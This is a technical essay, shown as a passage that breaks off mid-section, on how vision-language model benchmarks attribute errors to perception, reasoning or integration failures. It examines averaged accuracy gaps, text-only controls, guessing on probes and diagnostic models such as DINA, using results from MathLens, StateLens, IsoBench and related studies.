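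The three results are not independent, because a model is more likely to get a question wrong when it can't do one of the parts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 77% of such questions wrong on the full task, compared with 20.5% of the jointly solvable ones. Multiplying its three results as if they were independent would give 0.811 × 0.868 × 0.365 = 25.7%, far above the true 14.7%.

The published averages for MathLens are even less informative. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.9% when given the text description and 33.2% when given the plain redrawn diagram, but there is no published figure for how often it passed every probe. Based on these two scores, integration failures could be anything from none to 38.9% of the problems. Chung and colleagues note that their error categories come from sorting individual problems and can't be calculated from their table of accuracies.

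### Two flows that cancel

Subtracting full-task accuracy from the share of jointly solvable questions can underestimate the rate of integration failures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could do both parts on 71.5% of the chart questions and answered 63.5% correctly. The difference is 8.0 points, but integration failures made up 14.7% of the questions.

The reason is that some right answers come from questions that aren't jointly solvable. The 770 jointly solvable questions consist of 612 that the model got right and 158 that it got wrong. The 684 right answers consist of the same 612 and 72 more, on which the model failed one or both of the separate tests. Subtracting one total from the other removes the 612:

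770 − 684 = 158 − 72 = 86.

As percentages of all the questions, this is

71.5 − 63.5 = 14.7 − 6.7 = 8.0.

The gap is the number of integration failures minus the number of answers that were right despite a failed component. If those two numbers were equal, the gap would be zero, however many integration failures there were.

*DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap between averages as its measure. It tested 18 models on 12,000 school-level chemistry and biology questions with images. In its two-call pipeline, the model first describes the image and then answers from its own description without seeing the image again. The "integration gap" is the pipeline's accuracy minus the accuracy on the full task. It was positive for every open model, averaging 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, it was at most 0.8 points in chemistry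 and 0.7 in biology, and Kukreja and colleagues concluded that these three closed models had overcome the problem.

The result for the open models is more convincing. A positive gap of 7.8 points means that at least 7.8% of the questions were answered wrong on the full task but right through the pipeline, since any change in the other direction would have reduced the gap. But a gap near zero doesn't rule out integration failures. On 7,000 chemistry questions, a gap of 0.8 points is a net gain of 56 correct answers. The pipeline might have corrected 56 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, or corrected 556 and made 500 right answers wrong. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases.

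Many wrong answers can become right while many right answers become wrong. In a separate experiment on the original ChartQA questions, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to state the relevant chart values before answering, with the image still in view. Its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.4%, but this overall drop hides the answers that improved. Stating the values corrected 131 of the model's 333 errors and spoiled 513 answers that had been right.

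The pipeline in *DISSECT* also has no counterpart to *E*. The model's description is free text, and nobody scores it against a list of facts. If the model answers correctly in the second call, the description probably contained what it needed, but the model may also have guessed from the question. Guessing is a particular concern in biology, where the models' average score without the image was 68% of their score with it.

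*DISSECT* also measures a "perception gap", which overlaps with the integration gap. People added labels to each image describing what it shows, and the researchers subtracted the full-task accuracy from the accuracy with labels. They call an error that disappears when the labels are added "definitively perceptual". But Model 3 might well answer correctly if someone wrote 37 and 52 on the bars, even though it had no trouble reading them without labels. In terms of average accuracy, the perception gap equals the integration gap plus whatever the model gains when the human labels replace its own description. Any improvement from the pipeline is therefore part of both gaps.

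### A ladder of accuracies

Another way to use averages is to order several versions of the task from hardest to easiest and attribute the gain at each step to a different cause. In the StateLens results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the two-call pipeline lets the model read and solve separately, so its gain over the full task might measure integration failures. The text-only control replaces the model's readings with the true facts, so its gain over the pipeline might measure perception failures. The remaining errors might come from bad reasoning.

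| Version of the task | Accuracy | Gain | Presumed cause | Errors with that cause, counted by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | 63.5% | | | |
| Two-call pipeline | 75.1% | 11.6 points | Integration | 14.7% |
| Text-only control | 86.8% | 11.7 points | Perception | 13.4% |
| Perfect score | 100% | 13.2 points | Reasoning | 8.4% |

The ladder and the breakdown that follows are calculated from Wang and colleagues' published counts and accuracies, and do not appear in their paper. The last column uses their rule for double failures and gives percentages of all 1,077 questions. Both columns add up to 36.5 points of error, but reasoning is the largest cause in the ladder and the smallest when errors are counted by question.

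When the model extracts the right values in the pipeline's first call, the second call receives the same input as the text-only control. The researchers used deterministic decoding, so the same input always produces the same output. The pipeline therefore gets all 770 jointly solvable questions right, including the 158 integration failures. It fails whenever the model extracted the right values but couldn't solve the question from the true facts.

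An accuracy of 75.1% is 809 questions, which leaves 39 that the pipeline got right from wrong values. This can happen if, for example, the model reads 50 instead of 52 but still correctly says that bar B is taller than bar A. With these numbers, each step of the ladder can be broken down:

| Step | Questions | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 125 | 158 integration failures, plus 39 right pipeline answers from wrong values, minus 72 full-task answers that were right despite a failed component |
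| Perception | 126 | 106 errors where only extraction failed, plus 59 right full-task answers where only extraction failed, minus the 39 right pipeline answers from wrong values |
| Reasoning | 142 | 91 errors where only the control failed, plus 38 double failures, plus 13 right full-task answers where the control failed |

The count for the reasoning step differs most from the count by question. It includes every question the model failed in the text-only control, even the 13 it got right from the chart. It also includes the 38 double failures, because the model still gets them wrong when given the true values. StateLens counts these 38 as perception failures.

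The integration and perception steps look closer to the counts by question, but partly by luck. The integration step is only 3.1 points too low because the 39 extra right answers offset some of the 72 that the subtraction removes. These groups could be quite different sizes for another model or set of questions.

The ladder gives the practical gain from replacing direct answering with the two-call pipeline, which is 11.6 points on these questions, not 14.7. The pipeline corrects every integration failure, but it also gets wrong at least 33 questions that the model had answered correctly from the chart. Of the 72 right answers with a failed component, 12 came from questions where the extraction was right and the control failed, and the pipeline fails on all of those. The other 60 came after a failed extraction, and the pipeline got at most 39 of them right.

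## Does the text-only version pose the same problem as the image?

The text-only control replaces the image with the true facts in words. Evaluators who use it to sort errors assume that this swap removes only the work of perception. If the text is harder than the image in some way apart from perception, a model can fail the control on a problem it could have reasoned through from the diagram, and the evaluator may record an integration failure as a reasoning failure. If the text is easier in such a way, a model can pass the control without being able to do the reasoning the image requires, and the evaluator may record a reasoning failure as an integration failure.

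### Subtracting a step

Psychologists have argued about this kind of assumption since the nineteenth century. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time mental operations by subtraction. In his simplest task, people knew which syllable they would hear and repeated it as fast as they could. In another, they heard one of several syllables but responded to only one. The second task also required telling syllables apart, so Donders took the difference between the two reaction times as the time that step took.

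The subtraction is valid only if the harder task adds a step without changing the others, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. Oswald Külpe objected in the 1890s that a new task changes the whole process. Someone who knows that the syllable will be "ki" can get their mouth into position before hearing it, so the two tasks differ in more than discrimination. Likewise, the text-only control is valid only if deleting a step leaves the others unchanged.

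Karl Friston and colleagues raised the objection again in 1996, against brain-imaging studies that subtracted a scan of one task from a scan of another. They recommended factorial designs, which vary two components independently and show whether the effect of one depends on the other. For questions about images, that gives four conditions:

| | No facts in text | True facts in text |
|---|---|---|
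| **No image** | Blind baseline | Text-only control |
| **Image** | Full task | Image and facts together |

Most evaluations skip the condition that gives the model both the image and all the facts in text, but it directly tests whether removing the image removes only the need for perception. If so, the model should do equally well with and without the image, because it can get every fact from the text.

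### Missing facts and extra facts

The text and image versions of a problem must at least contain the same information. Chung and colleagues point out that MathVerse's versions don't always do so, because the text leaves out some geometric relations. Suppose the text says that O is the centre of a circle and angle AOB is 100 degrees, and asks for angle ACB. The answer is 50 degrees if C lies on the circle's larger arc, but nobody can solve the text version if only the diagram shows where C is.

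A text description can also contain more information than the image. In *IsoBench*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared models on images and equivalent texts in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess. They first had GPT-4 describe the science figures, but its descriptions often included reasoning and outside knowledge, which raised scores, so one of the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand. A model can pass the text-only control because the description supplies some of the reasoning, and its failure on the image then looks like an integration failure.

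It is hard to describe a photograph without either leaving out something the question needs or hinting at what matters. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) used 500 questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs. For 390 of them, the description was written without seeing the question. The other 110 descriptions were repaired to suit the question, which supplies the needed information but may also hint at what matters. The paper reports the gap between text and image separately for the two groups.

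### The same facts in a different form

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, built a benchmark called CrossMath to control for missing information. Each of its 250 puzzles is a grid of crossing equations with missing numbers, like an arithmetic crossword. A model gets the puzzle as an image, as a plain-text table or as both, and human annotators checked that the versions match. The results for Qwen3.5-Plus, a large commercial model, were:

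| Input | Missing numbers correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Image and text | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| Image | 35.7% | 12.4% |

Xu and colleagues argue that perception is not the main cause of the drop from 92.8% to 12.4%. Their best evidence is that models made few recognition errors when asked to convert the images to tables. They also note that accuracy on images falls as a missing number takes more steps to work out, from 42.3% to 5.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, even though the digits are no harder to read. But misreadings would also lower accuracy as steps increase, because a number one step away depends on reading two given numbers, and a number four steps away depends on at least five. A model that reads each number correctly 95% of the time and never makes an arithmetic mistake would get about 90% of the one-step numbers right (0.95²) and at most 77% of the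 four-step numbers (0.95⁵).

The table may help with more than reading digits. Its rows and columns show explicitly which cells are next to each other, whereas a model given the image has to work out the grid. Models did noticeably worse when Xu and colleagues removed the borders between cells, while changes of font, colour or background mattered less. A model can identify every number in the puzzle and still struggle with the layout. Whether that is a failure of perception or of integration depends on whether the evaluator counts "this cell is to the left of that one" as a fact the model must recover.

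The form of the symbols matters even when both versions are images. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), three commercial models reported which cells of a grid were filled. They got 84 to 91% of the cells right when the image showed the cells as the characters # and ., but only 60 to 73% when it showed filled cells as solid squares. Calling every cell empty would have scored about the same as the second result, since most cells were empty. Comparing a text table with a picture of squares therefore changes both the medium and the form of the symbols.

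IsoBench shows how much depends on the choice of text. Fu and colleagues' headline result is that models did worse with images, by 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini Pro. These models are now old, and the comparison uses the text format on which they did best. The text formats also differ widely among themselves. Asked who had won a chess game, Gemini Pro was right 45.7% of the time from a picture of the final board. Its accuracy was 69.8% from a list of the game's moves but only 8.1% from the standard one-line notation for the position. With the move list as the control, an evaluator would conclude that Gemini Pro can judge a chess game and has trouble with pictures. With the one-line notation, the same evaluator would conclude that it can't judge chess positions at all. (The move list also contains more information than the final board, so it isn't strictly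 equivalent.)

Sometimes the two versions call for different reasoning. One IsoBench task is to classify functions as even, odd or neither. A person looking at the graph checks whether it is symmetrical, but a person with the formula has to compare *f*(−*x*) with *f*(*x*). When deciding whether a curve was convex or concave, GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.8% from the graph and 65.6% from the formula. When counting the breakpoints of a function made of straight pieces, it scored 5.9% from the graph and 96.1% from code for the function. The information is the same in each pair, but passing the text version doesn't show that a model can do what the graph requires.

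Newer models are still sensitive to the form of the input. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on two IsoBench tasks, with each question given as text, as an image and as both. The models gave the same answer to all three versions for 80.9% of the questions on even and odd functions, but only 54.6% of those that asked for the maximum flow through a network.

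### The same words as a picture

An evaluator can keep the wording fixed by rendering a problem's text as an image. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) did this with competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and *VisTIRA* (2026) did it with another collection of mathematics problems. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did it with several text benchmarks and also used real pages from scientific papers.

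| Study | Questions | Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Lau and colleagues | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| *VisTIRA* | Mathematics (NuminaMath) | GPT-5 | 79.9% | 73.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | School mathematics (GSM8K) | GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% |
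| Sun and colleagues | Scientific papers (QASPER) | GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 77.3% |

Misreading explains little of the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B. When Lau and colleagues had it transcribe the image and then solve the problem from its own transcription, it scored 76.4%, about the same as from the original text. They also report that 92.4% of its wrong answers from images (133 of 144) came on problems it had transcribed correctly. This percentage would be high whatever caused the errors, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so it doesn't measure the share of integration failures. The model also got about 24.5% of the problems (some 122 of the 500) wrong from the original text, so most of the 133 could be ordinary reasoning failures.

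The same model lost about 5 points in one study and 63 in another. Sun and colleagues attribute the large losses to a change in how models respond. Most of the models they tested skipped the step-by-step working when given only an image, and wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter than for the text. The effect can depend on small details of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when the picture contained both the instruction and the problem, but 4.5% when the instruction was given separately as text. Lau and colleagues told models to reason in both versions, which may be why their gaps are smaller. They say differences in answer length do not explain the remaining gap.

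If a model works through the text version step by step but answers the image version without writing any steps, the comparison clearly violates pure insertion. The evaluator will record an integration failure on any problem the model could solve only by writing out the steps. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk in StateLens by telling the model not to explain its reasoning in any of the three tests, but models don't always comply. On the arithmetic and lookup questions in the Mixture set, Qwen3.5-9B wrote brief calculations on the full task, and it had no integration failures on the 218 questions whose parts it could do separately.

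Perception seems to matter more with natural pictures. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in text questions with matching pictures. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by around 20 with more. Longer inputs alone changed accuracy by at most a point, and visual input without natural pictures produced a much smaller gap. The paper concludes that most of the loss comes from failures to recognise what the pictures show.

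### What models can answer without looking

A question that needs no image can't test whether a model combines an image with reasoning. *X-Reasoner* (2025) removed 308 of MMMU's 900 questions because models answered them correctly in all three attempts with the image masked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 39.3% on the remaining 592 when given the images. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) uses many models' answers to estimate how much each model relies on text, on images and on combining the two. By its estimates, the second- and third-best models on MMMU were strong at textual reasoning but had limited ability to combine text and images.

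Questions that can be answered without the image make the rate of integration failure look too low. Suppose a model can do both parts of 100 questions but fails 20 of them (20%) on the full task. If 34 of the 100 can be answered without the image, and the model gets all of those right, it fails 20 of the 66 that do need the image, or 30%.

Guessing can have the opposite effect. A model that reads bars perfectly but can't compare two numbers might pick one at random. On 100 questions about which bar is taller, it would pass the text-only control about 50 times by luck. It would then get about 25 of those 50 wrong on the chart, and the evaluator would record 25 integration failures, though the model's only fault is in reasoning. This may affect the StateLens comparison questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 49% of them correctly from the chart, about the same as random guessing between the two bars.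 Sums and differences are much harder to guess.

A blind baseline will also fail to detect questions that need only the gist of an image. POPE asks whether a given object is in a photograph. In *Seeing without Looking*, seven models scored 47 to 51% on it with an entirely black image, which is chance level, so the benchmark seems to require vision. But the models still scored 74 to 81% with three quarters of each photograph blacked out, though some of the objects were presumably still visible. In a more targeted test, the researchers blacked out a rectangle around the object in photographs that contained it. The average probability of a "yes" fell from 93% to 61%, so the rest of the scene still favoured the right answer.

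A model's answer may also give no sign that it was produced without the image. Javadov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Asadi and colleagues in which models gave detailed descriptions of images they never received. A fluent description of a chart therefore doesn't prove that the model used the chart.

The usual remedy is to run the blind baseline on every question and compare each result with the result on the real image. MathLens does this with its "trivial" category for correct answers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) counts an answer as visual only if the model is right with the image and wrong with a black image of the same size. This comparison identifies individual questions the model answers correctly without the image, which an average would hide, but a lucky guess on the real image can still count as visual.

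### The image beside the facts

Wang and colleagues ran the fourth condition on their chart questions, giving the model the true values while keeping the chart in view. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 86.8% without the chart to 85.4% with it, and Molmo's fell from 94.3% to 92.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that is a net loss of 15 questions out of 1,077, compared with 158 integration failures. The chart may have caused more than 15 errors while correcting others, but on these averages its presence alone doesn't explain most of the failures.

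Other tasks show much more interference. In CrossMath, adding the image to a complete text version cut the share of puzzles Qwen3.5-Plus solved from 92.8% to 74.8%. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of spatial puzzles from text alone and only 2.8% when it also received pictures of them. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) found milder effects on IsoBench, where adding the image to the text helped little or not at all and sometimes made results slightly worse. For the grid puzzles, the text-only control removes a substantial distraction as well as the need for perception. A model that reasons well only without an image will pass the control, and its errors on the full task may look like integration failures.

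Removing the image can also make a question harder for the model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, did consistently worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model it is built on. If a model has trouble because the image is missing, the text-only control will overstate its reasoning failures. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* addresses this by pairing the text description with a black image, so that the model always receives an image. But a black image is an unusual input and may itself affect the model's answers.

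Wang and colleagues then tested which source the models followed when the text and the chart conflicted. They left the chart in view but replaced the true values in the text with false ones that implied a different answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the answer implied by the false values on 45.7% of questions, and Molmo did so on 38.4%. Wang and colleagues stress that the models often followed the text over the image, but this is partly because the prompt told them to use the values provided.

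With true values beside the chart, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the answer implied by the text 85.4% of the time. That rate fell by 40 points when the values were false and contradicted the chart, although false values should be about as easy to add or compare. Molmo's rate fell by 54 points. So the chart influences the answer even when the model has been told to rely on the text. When the text and chart are both shown, a correct answer could have come from either one, which is a good reason to remove the image from the main control. Also running the version with the image shows how much of the difference between the control and the full task comes from the image's presence alone.

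## Do correct probe answers show that the model saw what it needed?

The perception test needs the same scrutiny as the text-only control, because evaluators use its result to decide what caused a wrong answer. If a model passes, they conclude that it saw what it needed and look for another cause, so a model that passed without seeing the facts can be wrongly counted as an integration failure. If it fails, they blame perception, which assumes that the model needed those facts to answer correctly. When the model had seen enough to answer anyway, this can hide a real integration failure.

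### Facts without a probe

Coverage is the assumption that the probes or the extraction test include every fact the question needs. Suppose an evaluator uses the triangle in which AB equals AC and angle ABC is 50 degrees, and asks about the 50-degree label but not about the tick marks that show the two sides are equal. A model that overlooks the tick marks passes this perception test. It also solves the text version, which states that AB equals AC. When it then fails on the diagram, the evaluator records an integration failure, although the model's error was in perception.

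The probes in MathLens and StateLens are unlikely to omit necessary facts, because both start from recorded facts, but covering every necessary fact is much harder elsewhere. Chung and colleagues filtered about 2,000 candidate problems from outside geometry down to 200 for a supplementary set, then discarded 93 of those because they couldn't specify the necessary visual facts completely and unambiguously.

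### Guessing between two options

A MathLens probe offers two options, so a model that can't see the fact still passes about half the time by guessing. Suppose a model can solve 100 problems from text, but misses exactly one fact in each diagram and gets all 100 wrong on the full task. It will pass the probe for the missing fact on about 50 of them, and the evaluator will record those as integration failures, although every error came from perception. With four options per probe, about 25 would be mislabeled. A model that misses three facts in a diagram passes all the probes only one time in eight, so guessing mostly hides isolated misreadings.

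The risk also depends on which facts a problem uses. Chung and colleagues report probe accuracy for ten kinds of geometric relation. The table shows three models, including o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| What the probe asks about | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a segment | 86.6% | 93.4% | 98.9% |
| Perpendicular lines | 78.2% | 80.3% | 92.8% |
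| Triangles | 69.1% | 81.9% | 94.0% |
| Size of an angle | 68.1% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| Points on one circle | 65.6% | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Points on one line | 59.5% | 69.5% | 94.1% |
| Equal lengths | 57.4% | 67.6% | 95.6% |
| Quadrilaterals | 52.3% | 60.3% | 95.4% |
| Equal angles | 50.0% | 80.8% | 100.0% |
| Parallel lines | 49.0% | 78.8% | 95.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads a printed length fairly well but is at or near chance on parallel lines, equal angles and quadrilaterals. Chung and colleagues suggest that marks are easier to learn when they are on the element they describe than when a model has to compare marks in different parts of the diagram. The scores for equal angles are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that MathLens has only 26 such probes. With so few probes, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

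Some right answers are lucky guesses, and a simple correction estimates how many. Assume that a model always answers correctly when it has read the fact and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. A model that scores *p* has then read a share 2*p* − 1 of the facts. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on angle sizes, this share is 2 × 0.681 − 1 = 36.2%, so only about 53% of its right answers (36.2/68.1) would come from reading the angle. For o3, about 97% would. Right answers on this probe are therefore good evidence of perception for o3 but weak evidence for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

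Four options made weaker models more biased, so a simple alternative would be to ask each two-option probe twice, with the options swapped the second time. A model that guesses at random would get both right only one time in four, and one that always picks the first option would never get both right. Vo and colleagues set a stricter test of whether a model recognises what a photograph shows. It must answer four yes-or-no questions correctly, which would happen one time in 16 by random guessing. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in the StateLens extraction test, at least for charts, because a model is unlikely to write down 37 and 52 by chance.

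### Being told where to look

A probe also gives the model information that the full task doesn't. "Which angle measures 50 degrees? A. ABC B. BAC" reveals that some angle measures 50 degrees and narrows the search to two places. On the full task, the model has to find the 50-degree label without this help. If it can read the label only when directed to it, the evaluator will record an integration failure, though many people would call this a failure of visual search.

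A model can also use the options to reason towards an answer. In a transcript that Chung and colleagues reproduce, a model must decide whether points V, W and Z or points V, Y and Z lie on one line. It correctly chooses V, Y and Z, citing partly that this arrangement "aligns with typical geometric setups". Training without images can raise probe scores too. Revisual-R1, a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 68.1% to 82.3% on angle sizes after training on text alone. Chung and colleagues attribute part of such gains to models rechecking their first impressions. The probes evidently measure some reasoning as well as perception.

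StateLens helps the model in a different way. Its extraction prompt tells the model to read only the two numbers the question asks about and report them in order, without answering the question. For the lookup questions, the prompt also provides an outline with a place for each of the six values. The full-task prompt contains no such plan.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps show whether this matters. They told models to identify the two relevant values first and use them to solve the chart question, but still to return only the answer. If the models had failed the full task because they didn't know what to look for, this should have helped. Instead, accuracy fell for four of the five models (for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 63.5% to 59.1%) and rose by only 1.0 point for Qwen3.5-9B. One of the four, InternVL, mostly broke the required answer format, so its result is weak evidence. Not knowing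 what to look for therefore probably explains few of the integration failures on these charts. But the chart questions are simple and name the values needed, and finding the relevant marks in a geometry diagram may be harder. A similar experiment on MathLens would add a hint such as "look for equal sides" to the full task.

### How many probes must a model pass?

An extraction test gives one result per question, but MathLens has to combine about seven probe results into one. The first version of the paper refers only to "success in perception probes", and neither version gives a threshold when it defines the error categories. The rule that one wrong probe answer counts as a failure is therefore only inferred from an example.

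How often a model would pass a seven-probe test depends heavily on the rule. This table shows the pass rates under three rules, assuming the model's mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy on each probe | All seven right | At least six right | At least five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.8% | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| 80% | 21.0% | 57.7% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 47.8% | 85.0% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 69.8% | 95.6% | 99.6% |

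For a model that answers 95% of probes correctly, allowing one mistake cuts the share of problems on which it fails the perception test from about 30% to 4%. This looser rule would reclassify many perception failures as integration failures, even though the model is the same. Allowing two mistakes would let a model that guesses every answer pass more than a fifth of the time.

Mistakes probably aren't independent, because a cluttered diagram can make several facts hard to read at once. At 95% probe accuracy, the share of problems with all seven answers right could be as low as 65%, if no two mistakes fall on the same problem, or as high as 95%, if every problem with a mistake has all seven answers wrong. An evaluator should therefore publish the pass rule and the share of problems that pass, as well as the average probe accuracy.

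The strict rule probably also fails a model on many problems that it can answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 33.2% of MathLens problems correctly from the redrawn diagrams. If its mistakes on the seven probes were independent, it would need about 85% accuracy on each to get all seven right that often, and it exceeds that only on segment lengths. At 70% accuracy on each, it would get all seven right on about 8% of problems. Unless its mistakes are heavily concentrated in the same problems, most of its correct answers came on problems where it got at least one probe wrong.

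The formal solver confirms that the facts are enough to derive the answer, but not that every one of them is necessary. A model can misread a fact and still reach the answer if its solution doesn't use that fact or if it works the fact out from others. If it instead makes an unrelated mistake on the full task, the evaluator will still record a perception failure.

### Right answers after failed extraction

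The counts in StateLens show how often a model answers correctly without passing the perception test. The percentages here come from the question counts that Wang and colleagues published.

| Model and questions | Right on full task | Right after failed extraction | Accuracy when extraction failed | Accuracy when extraction succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, charts | 684 | 60 (9%) | 29% | 71% |
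| Molmo, charts | 625 | 118 (19%) | 45% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CLEVR | 12,647 | 4,399 (35%) | 30% | 43% |
| Molmo, CLEVR | 10,921 | 7,917 (72%) | 30% | 43% |

Extraction matters a great deal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on charts, but less for Molmo on CLEVR, where almost three quarters of the correct answers came after a failed extraction and accuracy was only 13 points higher when extraction succeeded.

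That makes Molmo's perception failures hard to interpret. StateLens attributes 18,745 of Molmo's CLEVR errors to extraction. But if Molmo had answered all the questions with failed extraction as accurately as it answered the others, it would still have got about 15,300 of them wrong. The comparison is rough because the questions with failed extraction may be harder in other ways. Even so, better extraction alone would probably not correct most of these errors.

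Guessing accounts for some of the right answers. A third of all the CLEVR questions ask for a comparison, with three permitted answers: first, second or equal. If the same proportion holds for the questions where extraction failed, random guessing on the comparisons would produce about 3,000 of the 7,917 right answers. Misreadings can also cancel out. A model that counts 2 and 4 objects instead of 3 and 5 still gets the difference right.

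A failed extraction doesn't always mean the visual information was missing, either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Molmo's language layers to write down the two counts before answering, and left the image encoder unchanged. Before training, Molmo extracted both counts correctly on 20.9% of the CLEVR questions. The fine-tuned model wrote both correctly on 87.9%. The encoder's output must have contained much of what Molmo needed, so many of the original failures probably arose when the language layers counted or reported the objects.

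On the human-written chart questions, the scoring is probably the main reason for the mismatch. Wang and colleagues checked their lists of needed facts for these 443 questions against the images before looking at the models' extractions.

| Model | Passed extraction | Solved from true facts | Right on full task | Passed both separate tests | Integration failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 245 | 364 | 356 | 201 | 20 |
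| Molmo | 120 | 330 | 360 | 91 | 11 |

Based on Molmo's totals, between 251 and 280 of its 360 right answers must have come after a failed extraction. To pass extraction, a model had to give every needed fact with the correct label and unit, and the scorers counted doubtful matches as wrong. For a question about which of ten countries had the highest value, the model had to report all ten values to pass extraction, but only had to name the country on the full task. Numerical answers could also be off by up to 5%, so the model that read 50 instead of 52 and answered 87 instead of 89 would count as right.

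Molmo had 11 integration failures, but the strict extraction test left only 91 questions on which it could have one. That is a rate of 12.1%, so the low count doesn't show that Molmo rarely fails to combine what it sees with what it can work out. Errors in the lists of facts don't seem to explain why Molmo answers many questions correctly after failing extraction. Of the 142 questions for which Wang and colleagues traced every fact to a cell in the chart's source table, Molmo passed extraction on 42 and answered 125 correctly.

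### When a rough reading is enough

When a model writes down its facts before answering, we can see whether it reached a right answer from wrong facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to do this. Of these models' right answers, 2.7 to 6.3% on the chart questions and 6.9 to 18.2% on the harder Mixture questions came with at least one wrong fact.

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed exact values to answer the multi-step arithmetic questions, but not to choose which of three groups had the middle number of objects. It wrote at least one wrong value on 46 of the arithmetic questions and got all 46 wrong. On the middle-group questions, it wrote wrong counts 86 times but still chose the right group 72 times, compared with about 29 expected from random guessing. Its choice always agreed with its written counts, so the wrong counts usually still put the correct group in the middle.

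An evaluator could instead pass an extraction if the extracted facts lead to the right answer. On the StateLens charts, the two-call pipeline for Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached the right answer from wrong values on 39 questions. Under the looser rule, any of those 39 that the model answered incorrectly from the chart could become integration failures, which would raise the total from 158 to at most 197. This rule would also pass a model that read 36 and 53 instead of 37 and 52, because the sum is still 89. Reporting the number of integration failures under both rules would show how much it depends on requiring exact reading.

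### Models with slips and guesses

Educational testing has a standard way to allow for students who guess correctly or make careless mistakes. The DINA model ("deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate") is one of the basic methods, which *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) credits to Junker and Sijtsma in 2001. It starts from a table called a Q-matrix, which lists the skills each question requires. Let *ξ* be 1 if a student has every skill the question requires, and 0 otherwise. Then

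P(right answer) = 1 − *s* if *ξ* = 1, and *g* if *ξ* = 0.

The slip parameter *s* is the chance that a student who has all the skills answers incorrectly. The guess parameter *g* is the chance that a student who lacks at least one of them answers correctly. The model estimates both parameters, along with each student's skills, from the pattern of answers across a test.

*Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) used DINA on students' answers to physics tests. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapted DINA to language-model benchmarks, on the grounds that multi-step mathematics questions often require several skills together. The work on multimodal item response theory, which belongs to the same tradition, covers vision-language models, but it estimates how well each model uses text and images, not whether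 the model read a particular fact.

DINA fits the three-test design. If the full task requires two skills, extracting the facts and solving from them, then an integration failure is a slip, and a right answer after failing either separate test is a guess. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the StateLens charts, the slip rate *s* would be the integration failure rate of 20.5%, and the guess rate *g* would be 72 ÷ 307 = 23.5%. These figures assume that the two separate tests measure the skills without error. A full DINA analysis would also allow for slips and guesses on the perception probes, so one right answer to a two-option question would count as weak evidence that the model had extracted the fact.

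It would need more data than MathLens provides, however, because one probe per fact isn't enough to tell a lucky guess from a correct reading. An evaluator could write several probes for each fact, with different wrong options. They could also treat a general ability, such as reading equal-length marks, as the skill and pool the probes across problems. Pooling could show which marks a model tends to misread, but not whether it misread one in a particular diagram.

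DINA would not remove the need for coverage either. The mechanics study warns that errors in the Q-matrix can lead to wrong diagnoses. If the evaluator leaves the tick marks out of the triangle's required facts, DINA will treat a model that missed them as having everything it needed and record its wrong answer as a slip.

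## Is the leftover error really a failure to combine?

An error is classed as an integration failure when the separate perception and reasoning tests don't explain it, so the category includes everything those tests miss. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this when they define integration as a residual "under standard coverage assumptions". Incomplete probes, lucky guesses and a text version that isn't equivalent to the image can all cause other errors to be misclassified as integration failures. Even if both tests were flawless, the model might have failed the full task by chance, or because the task stopped it from writing down steps it needed.

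### What chance alone would produce

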